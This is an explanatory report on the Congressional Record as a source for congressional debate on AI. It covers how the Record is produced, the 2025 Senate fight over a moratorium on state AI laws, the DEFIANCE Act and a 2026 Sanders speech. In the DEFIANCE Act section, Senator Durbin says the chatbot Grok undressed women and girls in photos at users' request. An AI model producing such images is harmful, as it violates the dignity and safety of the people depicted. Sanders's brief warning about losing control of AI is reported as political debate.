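# The Congressional Record as a source on US floor debate over AI

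## What the Congressional Record contains and how it is made

The Congressional Record is the printed account of proceedings on the floors of the US House and Senate. The Government Publishing Office (GPO) has issued it since 1873 for the days on which Congress meets. Each issue contains speeches, votes, bills and amendments, along with a good deal of text that no member spoke. Anyone quoting its debates on artificial intelligence therefore needs to know whether the words come from a live speech, a statement submitted afterwards or a newspaper article by someone else.

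Title 44 of the U.S. Code requires the Record to be "substantially a verbatim report of proceedings" and puts the Joint Committee on Printing in charge of its arrangement and style. The committee has five representatives and five senators and also oversees GPO, according to the Committee on House Administration Democrats' page *Joint Committee on Printing*. Each chamber controls the content of its own part of the Record. *House Practice* (2024), a guide to House procedure, sets out the rules in its chapter on the Record.

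The Constitution requires each chamber to keep a Journal, which is separate from the *Congressional Record*. The *Record*'s help page on govinfo, GPO's public website for official documents, describes it as the official record of proceedings and debates, but in the House the Journal is the official record of business. The Journals list votes, procedural steps and the progress of bills. *An Overview of the Congressional Record and Its Predecessor Publications*, a guide by the retired law librarian Richard J. McKinney (2002, last revised 2020), notes that they contain no debate, even in summary, so a reader who wants a member's reasons has to use the *Record*.

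The Record's daily summary lists committee meetings, but hearing testimony appears in separate volumes, such as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), which prints a single hearing with its witnesses' statements. Video of floor proceedings is another source, and for some purposes a better one. The cable network C-SPAN has carried House proceedings since March 1979 and Senate proceedings since June 1986, and McKinney reports that some courts have preferred its recordings when working out what Congress intended.

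### From the floor to the page

On June 3, 2025, Senator John Barrasso of Wyoming told the Senate that data centers for AI would need more power, and that to win a race with China "we need more energy, not less." His words are on page S3190 of that day's Congressional Record, which is produced overnight.

Official reporters, stenographers employed by each chamber, take down what members say on the floor. According to McKinney, the Senate has seven, who work in ten-minute shifts, and a senator receives an edited transcript within about an hour. In the House, the transcript goes to the member who controlled the floor, who normally shows it to the others who spoke. Mildred Amer (2008) writes in *Congressional Record*, a Congressional Research Service guide, that the reporters give copies to members and staff so that they can "refine the text." A speech has therefore usually gone through a member's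 office before it is printed.

GPO begins to receive transcripts at around 4 p.m., and more arrive every 45 minutes through the evening. Typesetting usually ends by 1:15 a.m., proofreading by 2:30, and the last plate goes to press by 4:45. McKinney took these times from a 1993 report, so they are a better guide to the order of the work than to the current schedule. As a rough check, the production stamp at the foot of the Senate pages for June 3, 2025 reads 1:36 a.m. on June 4, and the stamp on the House pages for June 5 reads 7:58 the next morning. Govinfo usually has the new issue online by 11 a.m., or later if a chamber sat late into the night. Each issue carries the date of the proceedings, so the issue dated June 3 came out on June 4.

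A member can also delay publication of a speech. Under the Joint Committee on Printing's *Laws and Rules for Publication of the Congressional Record* (2003 printing), a manuscript that GPO receives after midnight misses that day's issue. GPO instead prints a notice that the member addressed the chamber and that the remarks will appear later in another section. The member has 30 days to submit the speech, or 10 days once a session of Congress has ended.

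### Sections, page letters and editions

Each issue has four sections, and the letter in front of a page number identifies the section.

| Section | Letter | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Senate | S | Senate debate and votes, with statements and documents that senators add |
| House | H | House debate and votes, with words that members add to their speeches |
| Extensions of Remarks | E | Statements, tributes and documents that supplement what members said on the floor |
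| Daily Digest | D | A summary of the day, with page references, and lists of committee meetings |

Page numbers run continuously through each session, which lasts roughly a calendar year. The Daily Digest, at the end of the issue, is the quickest way to find something in it. For example, the Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2025) for February 27 lists a Senate vote of 51 to 47, with the vote's number and a reference to page S1424, where the vote appears.

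Extensions of Remarks is in practice a House section. Senators have hardly used it for several decades, and they have other ways to get documents into print. A statement on an E page is good evidence of a position a member wanted on record, but it does not indicate that any colleague heard it.

Some years after the daily edition described so far, GPO produces a bound edition, in which it drops the letters from the page numbers, numbers the pages continuously and rearranges some of the text. For example, if a House member submits a statement on a bill a few days after the debate, the daily edition prints it in Extensions of Remarks, but the bound edition places it directly after the general debate. Someone who consults only the bound edition may mistake the statement for part of the day's business unless they notice the typeface.

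The two editions are also cited differently. Barrasso's remark is currently cited as 171 Cong. Rec. S3190 (daily ed. June 3, 2025), where 171 is the volume for the year. In the bound edition, the same passage will have a new page number without the S, and the citation will give only the year, as in McKinney's older example, 123 Cong. Rec. 17,147 (1977). He advises readers to cite the bound edition once it exists. It generally takes more than five years to appear, so the daily edition is the one to cite for most of what Congress has said about AI in recent years.

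### Votes, consent and amendments

A few terms recur on almost every page of the Record. Unanimous consent means that a request is granted because no member present objects. On June 3 the Senate's majority leader, John Thune, used it to end a roll call for a quorum, and the presiding officer replied, "Without objection, it is so ordered." In a voice vote, members call out yes or no together and the chair judges which side has won, so individual votes are not recorded. A roll-call vote, such as the Senate's 2025 vote on a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, records each member's position by name.

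A senator submits an amendment by filing its text, which then appears in the Record with a number. To propose the amendment, a senator calls it up on the floor for the Senate to consider. Many submitted amendments are never proposed, so an amendment's full text appearing in the Record does not show that the Senate debated it.

### What "substantially verbatim" allows

House rules permit members to correct only the grammar, typography and technical details of their remarks. The Senate likewise allows minor corrections but no changes of substance. House members can obtain unanimous consent to "revise and extend" their remarks. Revising means making those same small corrections, and extending means adding text. GPO must print the added text in a distinctive type after the words the member spoke, which cannot be removed. If a member makes substantive changes to a speech, the House section carries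 it twice, first as delivered and then as revised.

Members routinely get permission to extend their remarks. The manager of a bill typically asks that all members have five legislative days to add remarks on it, and nobody objects. At the start of each Congress, the House also gives every member standing permission to put material of up to two pages into Extensions of Remarks.

The word "substantially" also covers omissions. According to Budget Counsel's copy of the *House Rules and Manual*, the House's reporters leave out what members say without recognition from the chair. They therefore omit interruptions when the speaker has not yielded, words spoken after the gavel at the end of a member's time, and the remarks of two members who talk at once. The House can also order the removal of remarks that break its rules of debate. As a result, the Record may make a disorderly debate look calm.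 Corrections are limited to mistakes in transcription or printing, so if a member misstates what an AI bill would do and the reporter takes it down accurately, the misstatement stays in the Record.

### The marks for unspoken text

The first page of each chamber's section has a key. In the Senate section, a bullet marks statements or insertions that no senator spoke on the floor. The House section uses a different typeface for such material, according to the key in the Congressional Record for June 5, 2025. The House section also prints the time at intervals on the 24-hour clock (1407 is 2:07 p.m.), which readers can use to find a speech on video.

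Documents by other people follow a separate convention. The member asks aloud for consent to print a letter, report or article, and GPO sets it in smaller type than the speech. In the Congressional Record's *Joint Committee on Printing Rules of Procedure* (2019), Senator Roy Blunt asks to have a set of committee rules printed, and the text of the rules follows a note that there was no objection. Blunt spoke only the request, but the rules have no bullet to show that they were not read aloud.

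From 1978 the House also used bullets, but only for statements that were wholly unspoken. A member who spoke at all during a debate could revise the remarks so that added passages looked as if he had delivered them. In 1985 the House asked for distinctive type instead, and the following year it asked for the change to be permanent. The Senate kept the bullet. In its 2003 text, the Joint Committee on Printing's rule still applied the bullet only to statements of which "no part" was spoken, so it did not cover a senator who read one paragraph aloud and handed in ten more.

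*A User's Guide to the Congressional Record* (Amer 2008) states that, with unanimous consent, the Senate prints undelivered remarks as if a senator had spoken them. Undelivered remarks are easier to identify in the House, which prints them in a different typeface. Govinfo supplies each issue as both a PDF and plain text, but only the PDF shows the typeface.

Even a correctly marked page can leave it unclear which language a member spoke. On June 5, 2025, Pablo José Hernández of Puerto Rico announced that he would offer his remarks in Spanish. The Record prints a long English statement and then a Spanish one, under a note that describes the Spanish as a translation of "the statement made in English." Yet the chair then asks him to submit a transcript in English. He most likely spoke in Spanish and submitted the English text, as House policy on foreign languages would require. But the note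 suggests that he spoke in English, and only the recording could show which language he used.

### The Graham–Kyl exchange

The best-documented case of inserted text that reads like live debate reached the U.S. Supreme Court (2006) in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld*. Salim Hamdan, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, was challenging the military commission set up to try him. In December 2005 Congress had passed the Detainee Treatment Act, which limited courts' power to hear such challenges. The government asked the Court to dismiss Hamdan's case, arguing that the limit applied to cases already under way.

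The Record for December 21, 2005 seemed to help the government, because on pages S14263 and S14264 two of the act's sponsors, Senators Lindsey Graham and Jon Kyl, discuss it in terms that support the government's reading. The passage has no bullet, and the two senators relied on this in a brief to the Court. Slate reported that they argued the Record "is presumed to reflect live debate" unless it carries a mark to the contrary.

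Hamdan's lawyers answered that the conversation had never taken place. They pointed to C-SPAN's recording of the debate before the voice vote that day, in which neither senator appears. Senate officials confirmed to Slate that the exchange had been inserted into the Record. According to Slate, a senator makes such an insertion by signing the statement and writing "live" on it, and the chamber routinely consents.

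The Court wrote in a footnote that the statements "appear to have been inserted into the Congressional Record after the Senate debate." It cited the brief from Hamdan's side and Kyl's reference, on page S14260, to the "now-completed" defense bill that included the act. It gave more weight to what senators had said during the debate, all of which, in its view, favored Hamdan's reading. The footnote supported the Court's refusal to dismiss the case, which rested mainly on the wording of the act and on earlier drafts that Congress had rejected.

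According to SCOTUSblog, the Justice Department replied that Graham had argued for the same reading for weeks before the bill passed, so the insertion did not invent his position. Senator Jeff Sessions complained in the Congressional Record later in 2006 that Hamdan's lawyers had misled the Court about the nature of the Senate statements. These objections concern what the senators believed and when they made it known, and do not show that the two men had the conversation printed under their names. The recording and the Senate's own officials indicate that they did not, and that evidence is hard to rebut. House rules forbid members to insert an entire conversation that did not occur on the floor.

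## The 2025 debate over a moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to a large tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the clause on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. The exchange just before that vote is on pages S4066 to S4068 of the Record. The text of an amendment fills most of that space, and only two senators spoke on the substance.

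### Preemption, reconciliation and the Byrd rule

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. Congress usually preempts state rules by setting a national rule in their place, but the moratorium would have suspended state AI laws without setting one. By then, state lawmakers had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in their 2025 sessions, The Spokesman-Review reported, citing the National Conference of State Legislatures.

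The clause was part of H.R. 1, a reconciliation bill. Most contested bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, but a reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority. The Byrd rule (section 313 of the Congressional Budget Act of 1974) bars reconciliation bills from including provisions that do not affect the federal budget. Any senator can enforce it by raising a point of order, a formal objection that a provision breaks the rules. If the chair upholds the objection, the provision is removed from the bill unless three-fifths of the Senate votes to waive the rule.

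The Daily Digest in the Congressional Record for June 30 records a vote on an unrelated amendment about Medicaid and citizenship. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who later led the move to strike the moratorium, had proposed it. Fifty-three senators voted to waive the Byrd rule for the amendment, short of the 60 needed, and it fell. The moratorium would also have needed 60 votes if a Byrd rule challenge to it had succeeded, and Republicans held only 53 seats.

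### The House text and the House debate

The moratorium began as section 43201(c) of the House bill. As the National Law Review quotes it, no state or locality "may enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models" for ten years after enactment. The ban also covered AI systems and "automated decision systems." A state could still have passed an AI law, but could not have enforced it until the ten years were over.

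*Trump's 'big, beautiful' bill could block states from regulating AI* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reported that the clause surprised people who follow the technology industry and outraged state governments. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved it on May 14 by 29 votes to 24, along party lines. Republicans revised it before the floor vote. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, the new wording applied to state laws "limiting, restricting or otherwise regulating" AI that had entered interstate commerce, and exempted laws that impose criminal penalties. The House passed the bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214.

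The House first had to adopt a rule, the resolution that sets the terms for debating a bill. Debate on the rule ran from shortly before midnight on May 21 until after 2:30 a.m. (Congressional Record, pages H2220 to H2233), and nobody mentioned AI. Jim McGovern of Massachusetts, who led the Democrats, attacked the bill's provisions by page number, from favors for polluters on page 247 to gun silencers on page 1,024. He also objected that the bill imposed costs on the states without paying for them. That objection was an obvious opportunity to bring up the ban on enforcing state AI laws, but speakers on both sides argued about food assistance instead.

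The rule allowed no amendments from the floor, so members could not propose to strike the moratorium and vote on it separately. The 215 votes were for a bill of more than a thousand pages, so they are weak evidence of how many members wanted the moratorium.

House members did argue about the moratorium elsewhere. MeriTalk's *AI Regulation Debate Heats Up as House OKs State Preemption Bill* describes a clash over it in an Energy and Commerce subcommittee hearing on May 21, hours before the rule debate began. The subcommittee's chairman, Gus Bilirakis of Florida, said Congress had to protect citizens and "ensure that we don't cede U.S. AI leadership." On June 5, two weeks after the House vote, House California Democrats (2025) wrote to the Senate's leaders to express their "strong objections."

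### Markey's speech of June 3

The Senate's debate takes up more of the Congressional Record. On June 3, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts attacked the House text at length. The Record prints his speech under the title *AI Civil Rights Act* on pages S3193 and S3194, three pages after Barrasso's remark about energy for data centers, and mistakenly attributes it to another senator.

Markey called the clause a "blanket" ban, "buried nearly 300 pages into this bill." He cited two letters to Congress opposing it, one sent that morning by 260 state lawmakers from all 50 states, half of them Republicans and half Democrats, and the other sent a few weeks earlier by 40 state attorneys general. He did not ask to have either letter printed, so the Record has only his description of them. The Record also does not show who organized the lawmakers' letter, but Pluribus News' *GOP state lawmakers blast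 federal AI regulation moratorium* reports that an advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, coordinated it.

He said states could lose the power, for example, to stop social media platforms from aiming ads for dangerous weight-loss drugs at teenage girls, to protect older patients from algorithms that wrongly deny them care, and to protect workers from biased hiring tools. He compared the moratorium to Congress's failure to regulate social media over the previous decade, which he blamed for a crisis in teenagers' mental health. He said Congress should pass national rules if it wanted them, and he offered his own AI Civil Rights Act, which would require companies to find and correct bias in algorithms that make decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and healthcare.

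Markey overstated some of this. "Blanket" was too strong, because the House text had exceptions, including the one for criminal penalties. He also cited an expert who thought the wording could "break the internet itself," but he did not name the expert or explain how that would happen. His three examples are more persuasive, because they all involve software that scores people or selects what they see, and the clause covered automated decision systems as well as AI in the narrower sense.

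Near the end of the speech, Markey argued that a ban on enforcing state laws had no effect on the federal budget and therefore could not be in a reconciliation bill. If Senate Republicans kept the House language, he said, "I will raise a point of order against it."

### The Senate rewrite and Cantwell's speech

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, rewrote the House moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. To receive the money, a state would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. The Spokesman-Review put the size of the broadband program at $42.5 billion. States could turn down the money and keep enforcing their laws, so the condition was not strictly preemption, but it might have had much the same effect on states that needed the money.

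The change also helped with the Byrd rule, since a condition on spending is easier to defend as a budget measure than a ban alone. The Senate parliamentarian, a nonpartisan official who advises on the rules, allowed the new version to stay in the bill, according to Raw Story's *'Reject this': State lawmakers beg Congress to ditch key megabill provision*. The parliamentarian gives such advice off the floor, and the Daily Digest for June 30 lists several Byrd rule objections to other provisions but none to the AI section. A reader with only the Record would therefore see Markey's threat on June 3 but not its outcome.

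Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Senate Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, spoke against the rewritten version on June 29. The committee's *Cantwell Shines a Light on the Ugly in Republicans' Big Beautiful Bill* gives highlights of the speech. She accused Cruz of "holding broadband money hostage." She also pointed out that Greg Abbott, the governor of Cruz's state, had just signed a law on self-driving vehicles, which she said was the kind of regulation Cruz wanted to stop.

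She mainly argued that opposition crossed party lines. She named the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, and she asked to enter two letters into the Record. In the first, state attorneys general warned that the bill would affect "hundreds of existing and pending state laws." In the second, 17 Republican governors wrote, "We must curb AI's worst excesses while also encouraging growth." The attorneys general appear to have been describing the earlier House text, since Pluribus News dates their letter to May. Their warning applied less directly to the later version, which a state could escape by refusing the money.

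Cantwell also disputed the argument that the moratorium would help the United States compete with China. She argued that it would take away a tool states could use against Chinese AI companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, at a time when a federal law "isn't going to happen anytime soon." The moratorium's wording supports her first point, since neither the House clause nor the later compromise made an exception for foreign systems.

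### The compromise in amendment 2602

By the time the Senate began voting on amendments on June 30, Cruz and Blackburn had agreed on a shorter moratorium. On June 18, Blackburn had appeared with Cantwell and two state attorneys general and said that "we do not need a moratorium," according to The Spokesman-Review. The agreement became amendment 2602, and the Congressional Record prints its full text on pages S4066 and S4067.

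The amendment would have replaced section 40012, the Senate's version of the moratorium. It would have added $500 million to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program, including $25 million for negotiating bulk discounts, and allowed states to spend BEAD money on infrastructure for AI as well as for internet service. Any state that took a share of the $500 million would have had to observe a five-year "temporary pause", during which neither the state nor its cities and counties could enforce laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce.

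If a state broke the pause, the Commerce Department official in charge of BEAD could "deobligate grant funds awarded to an eligible entity," that is, cancel them. The phrase is not limited to the new $500 million, so a state that accepted a small share of that money and then enforced an AI law could apparently have lost its earlier broadband grants too.

The exceptions are the hardest part to read, and they were what the bargaining had been about. States could go on enforcing laws whose main purpose and effect was to make AI easier to deploy, for example by speeding up permits. They could also enforce "generally applicable" laws, meaning laws that are not aimed at AI in particular. The amendment listed some of these:

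- laws against unfair or deceptive business practices
- laws on child online safety and child sexual abuse material
- rights over a person's name, image, voice or likeness
- the common law, which judges develop through their decisions

The last condition was that such a law had to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden." The amendment does not define this phrase or specify who would apply it. Suppose a state used a general law on child safety online to demand costly changes to chatbots. The company could reply that the burden on AI was disproportionate, and the state might have to win that argument before it could enforce the law. A statute written specifically for chatbots would have had even less protection, because it would not be generally applicable. The amendment also lacked the House's exemption for criminal penalties.

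Several groups thought the compromise was still too broad. In a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee published, the American Civil Liberties Union warned that the compromise would weaken state protections against discrimination in housing, credit, education and employment.

### The withdrawal and the vote

On page S4066, Majority Leader Thune obtained unanimous consent for a list of six amendments. The first was amendment 2602, and the second was Blackburn's amendment 2814, to strike the entire moratorium. An earlier agreement, on page S4040, allowed two minutes of debate before each roll-call vote, divided equally between the two sides, so the speeches that followed were very short.

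Cruz called up amendment 2602 and then explained why he was giving it up. He said the Blackburn-Cruz deal "would have passed easily," but "the other side backed out" a couple of hours earlier. He said President Trump had told him the night before that the deal was terrific. According to Cruz, it protected children and the rights of creative artists, but "outside interests" opposed it. He listed China, which he said hated the deal because China wanted to win the race for AI, along with Governor Gavin Newsom of California, other Democratic politicians, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten, transgender groups and left-wing groups that wanted to "mandate woke AI."

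He then withdrew the amendment. He suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote because many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter." A voice vote would not have recorded how each senator voted.

Blackburn replied that there had been "problems with the language" and thanked Cruz for his work. She called up amendment 2814, which she had offered with Cantwell and whose entire text is "Strike section 40012." She said, "This body has proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology." She said Congress had not passed an online privacy law or two bills dealing with AI, the NO FAKES and COPIED Acts, while the states were protecting children online and the names, images and likenesses of entertainers, broadcasters and authors. She then asked for the yeas and nays, or a roll-call vote. Enough senators supported the request, and the clerk called the roll.

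The vote, recorded on page S4068, was 99 to 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against. Nobody had used the opposing side's minute to defend the moratorium, and Tillis did not explain his vote there. This issue of the Record is dated June 30, although the vote took place early on July 1.

### The case for the moratorium

Cruz's minute of speaking time contains the only defense of the moratorium in this exchange, and he spent most of it on the deal's opponents. His list of them left out the Republican governors and the Heritage Foundation, whose objections Cantwell had described to the Senate two days earlier. He offered no evidence about China's view of the deal. His report of Trump's approval is evidence of what Cruz told the Senate, but only Trump or another witness could confirm that Trump approved.

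The policy argument is more serious than his delivery of it. AI products are sold across state lines, and a company that serves the whole country may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or build different versions for different states. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio made a related point off the floor. Jackson (2025), in *'Big Beautiful' Bill Blocking US State-Based AI Regulations Passes House*, quotes him as saying it was "extraordinarily important" for the federal government to be the one that sets interstate commerce. The thousand state bills that opponents saw as evidence of states doing their job could equally support this argument. Moreno seems to have been presiding when Cruz withdrew the amendment, because his name is the last one printed for the chair before the exchange. The chair replied only that Cruz had the right to withdraw it.

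Blackburn answered this argument by saying that Congress had no national rules to replace the state ones, and Cantwell had said much the same. Cruz did not respond to this point on the floor. A pause is easier to justify if federal legislation is likely to follow, and these two senators, who were from different parties and both worked on technology bills, doubted that it would.

### What the 99 votes count

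Tillis cast the only vote against striking the moratorium, so the 99 senators who voted to strike it include Cruz, who had written it and had defended the compromise minutes before. Moreno also voted to strike it. The vote therefore does not prove that 99 senators opposed federal preemption of state AI laws.

Cruz's withdrawal of amendment 2602 had also changed the choice, because a vote against Blackburn's amendment was now a vote to keep section 40012 with its original ten-year moratorium. A senator who liked the five-year compromise but thought ten years too long had good reason to vote yes. So did a senator who favored either version but saw no point in defending a provision that its sponsor had abandoned.

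Cruz's claim that the deal would have passed easily is plausible, but the Senate never tested it. With 53 Republicans in the Senate, he could have lost three and still won with the vice president's tie-breaking vote, even if every senator outside the party had opposed him, so Blackburn's departure alone would not have defeated the deal. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska was another likely loss, because page S4084 of the Congressional Record (2025) lists her as a cosponsor of amendment 2814, together with the Democrats Amy Klobuchar and Andy Kim. The page does not give the time they signed on. Still, cosponsors choose to attach their names to a proposal, and these three names, along with Blackburn's and Cantwell's, are better evidence of real opposition to the moratorium than the other 94 votes.

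The tally shows that the moratorium had become hard to defend in public. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* stresses the opposition of governors, attorneys general and groups on both left and right. That pressure probably had an effect, as Cruz's own remark that colleagues would rather not vote suggests. The vote does not show how many senators would have supported a shorter or narrower moratorium.

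### The bargaining outside the chamber

The Record does little to explain why the deal collapsed. Cruz used the phrase "backed out," and Blackburn cited "problems with the language." The *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) from the consultancy FGS Global quotes a fuller reason from Blackburn, who said that without a federal privacy framework in place, the provision could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives." This criticism is much sharper than the one she made on the floor, and it targets a text she had helped to negotiate. It is also consistent with what she had said on June 18, which suggests that the brief agreement with Cruz was the exception. None of these sources describes the conversations in which she made the deal and left it.

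The July 2 issue of the Congressional Record shows the House taking up the Senate's version of the bill. In the table of contents on page H3059, the Commerce Committee's part ends at section 40011, without the moratorium. A search for "artificial intelligence" in the same table finds section 50404, on "transformational artificial intelligence models," but that is a separate provision in the energy part of the bill. Digital Policy Alert's *Budget reconciliation Bill was adopted without moratorium* records that the House agreed to the Senate's changes on July 3.

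## Other AI speeches, bills and inserted documents, 2023 to 2026

On July 14, 2025, eleven days after giving final approval to H.R. 1, the House debated a much smaller AI bill, H.R. 1770, the Consumer Safety Technology Act (Congressional Record, pages H3212 to H3214). The bill would require the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency that deals with dangerous household goods, to start a pilot program using AI. The agency could choose among four uses: tracking injuries, identifying hazards, looking for recalled products still on sale, and identifying imports that customs should refuse. The rest of the bill would require studies of digital tokens and of blockchain, the shared ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies.

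### A House debate under suspension of the rules

The House took up H.R. 1770 under suspension of the rules, a procedure for bills that leaders expect to pass easily. It limits debate to 40 minutes, bars floor amendments, and requires two-thirds of the votes for passage.

Three members spoke, all in favor. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, said the government should get the same benefits from AI as private companies. Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat and the bill's sponsor, argued that "the crooks are already using AI" and that the authorities needed it too. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the Democrat in charge of his party's time, also asked Republicans to oppose President Trump's efforts to weaken the agencies that would carry out the bill. The time marks printed in the Congressional Record show that the three men used less than half of their 40 minutes. There is a mark for 3:10 p.m. before the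 previous bill and one for 3:20 in the middle of this debate, but none for 3:30 by the end of page H3214.

The chair judged from the voice vote that two-thirds had voted yes. Latta, who was on the winning side, asked for a recorded vote, and the chair postponed it. The recorded vote is on page H3231 of the Record, 17 pages after the debate. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of July 14, 2025* (2025) gives the result as 336 to 36, with 32 Republicans and four Democrats against.

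None of the 36 opponents spoke in the debate, so readers can't learn their reasons from it. They may have disliked the AI program, the blockchain study or new work for a federal agency. The debate is good evidence of how supporters presented the bill, and the vote shows that the bill had wide support in both parties. Neither is much evidence of what the House thinks of regulating AI, because the bill regulates only how one agency tries out the technology.

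Page H3231 also has a short statement from Juan Ciscomani of Arizona about the vote just before this one. He wrote that he would have voted yes if he had been present. Members often insert such explanations after missing a vote to put their position on record, but this doesn't change the tally.

The Record also prints the debate and the vote separately for the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a 2025 law that makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI fakes, without their consent. On page H1669 of the Record for April 28, 2025, the House takes up the bill as "unfinished business" and votes without further debate. The arguments appear earlier in the proceedings.

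### The DEFIANCE Act and unanimous consent

The DEFIANCE Act would let people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos) that show them without their consent. Its Senate sponsor, Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, asked for unanimous consent to pass it in 2024 and again in 2026. One senator blocked the first request, and nobody objected to the second.

The Congressional Record's *Unanimous Consent Request--S. 3696* (2024) covers the first attempt, on June 12, 2024, on pages S4039 and S4040. Durbin told the Senate about a high school in his state where at least 22 students had learned they were in deepfakes. One was a prom photograph of two girls, altered to remove their clothes. He also quoted a letter in which the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, called the bill a "narrowly-tailored solution." He did not ask to have the letter printed,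 so readers have only the words he selected. When a member inserts a whole letter, as Cantwell asked to do with two during the moratorium debate, readers can check its argument and see who signed it. Inserting a letter shows that the member wanted colleagues to have it, but not necessarily that the member agreed with all of it.

Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, objected. She said she strongly supported the bill's purpose but found its definitions too broad. In her view, websites that unknowingly hosted a deepfake could face many lawsuits, which would discourage American companies from developing new technology. She preferred a bill by Cruz and Klobuchar that she said was aimed at publishers and people who knowingly distributed the images. Durbin replied that "there is no liability under this proposed law for tech platforms." He added that victims could sue only those who knew that the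 person shown had not consented, or who recklessly disregarded the possibility.

A single objection stopped the bill that day. *Senate Republican Blocks Durbin's Attempt to Tackle Nonconsensual, Sexually-Explicit Deepfakes*, a press release from the Senate Judiciary Committee, which Durbin then chaired, has an accurate title that omits Lummis's support for the bill's aim. Her objection is also poor evidence of what other senators thought. The Senate passed the bill with substitute text by voice vote on July 23, less than six weeks later, according to BillSponsor's *Senate Bill 3696*, a page on a legislation-tracking website. The bill then stalled in the House, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

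Durbin reintroduced the bill on May 21, 2025, as S. 1837. According to BillSponsor, the text is on pages S3059 and S3060 of that day's Record. Senators can have a bill printed when they introduce it, often with a statement explaining why they want it. That printing is evidence of what the sponsor first proposed, and a later version may differ a good deal. The Senate passed S. 1837 without amendment, so the introduced and passed texts should match.

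The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026, and the debate begins on page S143 of the Record. Durbin was the only senator who spoke on it. He asked the Senate to take the bill from the Judiciary Committee, and the clerk read its title. Durbin then asked for passage, and the chair replied, "Without objection, it is so ordered." The Record prints the full text from page S145, although nobody had read it aloud. The bill covers fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from a real image, even if a label identifies them as fake.

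This entry proves that the Senate passed the bill, but it does not show how many senators favored it or were present. It also does not explain why Lummis stayed silent. She may have been satisfied with the new text, or decided that a second objection was not worth making.

### Durbin's errors and a change of position

Durbin's January speech contains at least one probable mistake. He said Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's version of the bill had "passed the House of Representatives," but in the same speech he urged the House to take the bill up and said Congress "didn't get it done" last time. He probably meant that she had introduced it with support from both parties. Quoting only his first statement would therefore probably misstate the bill's status.

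One of his statistics was also older than it sounded. In June 2024 he said the number of pornographic deepfake videos online had increased ninefold in five years, and that people had viewed them almost 4 billion times. In January 2026 he said the number had risen 900 percent since 2019, and again gave almost 4 billion views. He appears to have reused the research from the first speech in the second. He also changed the ninefold increase to 900 percent, which would be a tenfold increase. He had a more recent figure from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, whose count of AI-generated child abuse images rose from 5,000 in 2023 to over 485,000 in the first half of 2025.

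His account of who could be sued matters more, because it concerns what the bill does. In 2024 he told Lummis that tech platforms would face no liability. In 2026 he complained that Grok, the chatbot on the social media platform X, was undressing women and girls in photographs at users' request, and that X had failed to stop it. He said of Grok and X that "if they are guilty of such reckless misconduct, they can be sued."

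The two statements may be compatible. Grok makes the images, and a company that makes a deepfake is in a different position from one that hosts somebody else's. The bill's text had also changed since Durbin's first request. But he did not explain the difference on the floor, and he criticized X for leaving images online as well as for creating them. Lawyers can cite a sponsor's words in the Record for either reading, which is a good reason to start with the text of the bill.

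Between the two requests, Durbin tried to attach the bill to the annual defense bill. Sen. Durbin's office (2025) announced on September 9, 2025, that he had filed it as amendment 2992. The announcement does not cover what happened to the amendment afterward, but it could not have become law by his January speech, in which he said that victims still had "no civil legal remedy." Cruz's amendment 2602 is a surer example of an amendment that the Record printed but the Senate never voted on.

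### Sanders on jobs and the loss of human control

Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, gave a long speech on AI on February 25, 2026 (pages S673 and S674). He argued that AI was a project of billionaires who would gain wealth and power while workers lost their jobs, and that Congress was "way, way behind."

Sanders built much of his case on the industry's own words. He quoted Elon Musk as saying that AI and robots "will replace all jobs," and Bill Gates as saying that humans "won't be needed for most things." He also cited OpenAI's charter, which describes a mission to build systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The speech is evidence of what Sanders chose to present to the Senate, but it does not identify the original interviews or articles, which a reader would need to establish what Musk or Gates meant. Sanders also cited Demis Hassabis, the head of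 Google DeepMind, as saying that the AI revolution would be ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and ten times faster. Sanders himself multiplied the two figures to conclude that it would have "100 times the impact."

His figures on jobs vary in strength. A report he released as ranking member of the Senate's labor committee found that AI and robotics could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years, including 89 percent of jobs in fast food. He gave no method, so readers can't judge the forecast from the page. He also cited a Stanford paper that found a 16 percent relative decline in employment for younger workers in jobs exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service. This finding supports his argument much better because it measures a decline that has already happened, though it covers a narrower group than the workers he was worried about.

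Sanders then warned that people could lose control of AI. He said that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, had told him there was a real chance of this. He also pointed out that developers do not fully understand how their systems make decisions. He disagreed with Barrasso and Cruz on China, saying the United States should not race anyone to eliminate jobs or "build an AI that destroys the planet."

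He ended by promising a bill to ban new AI data centers, which he called a "moratorium." Unlike the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, this one was meant to slow AI down.

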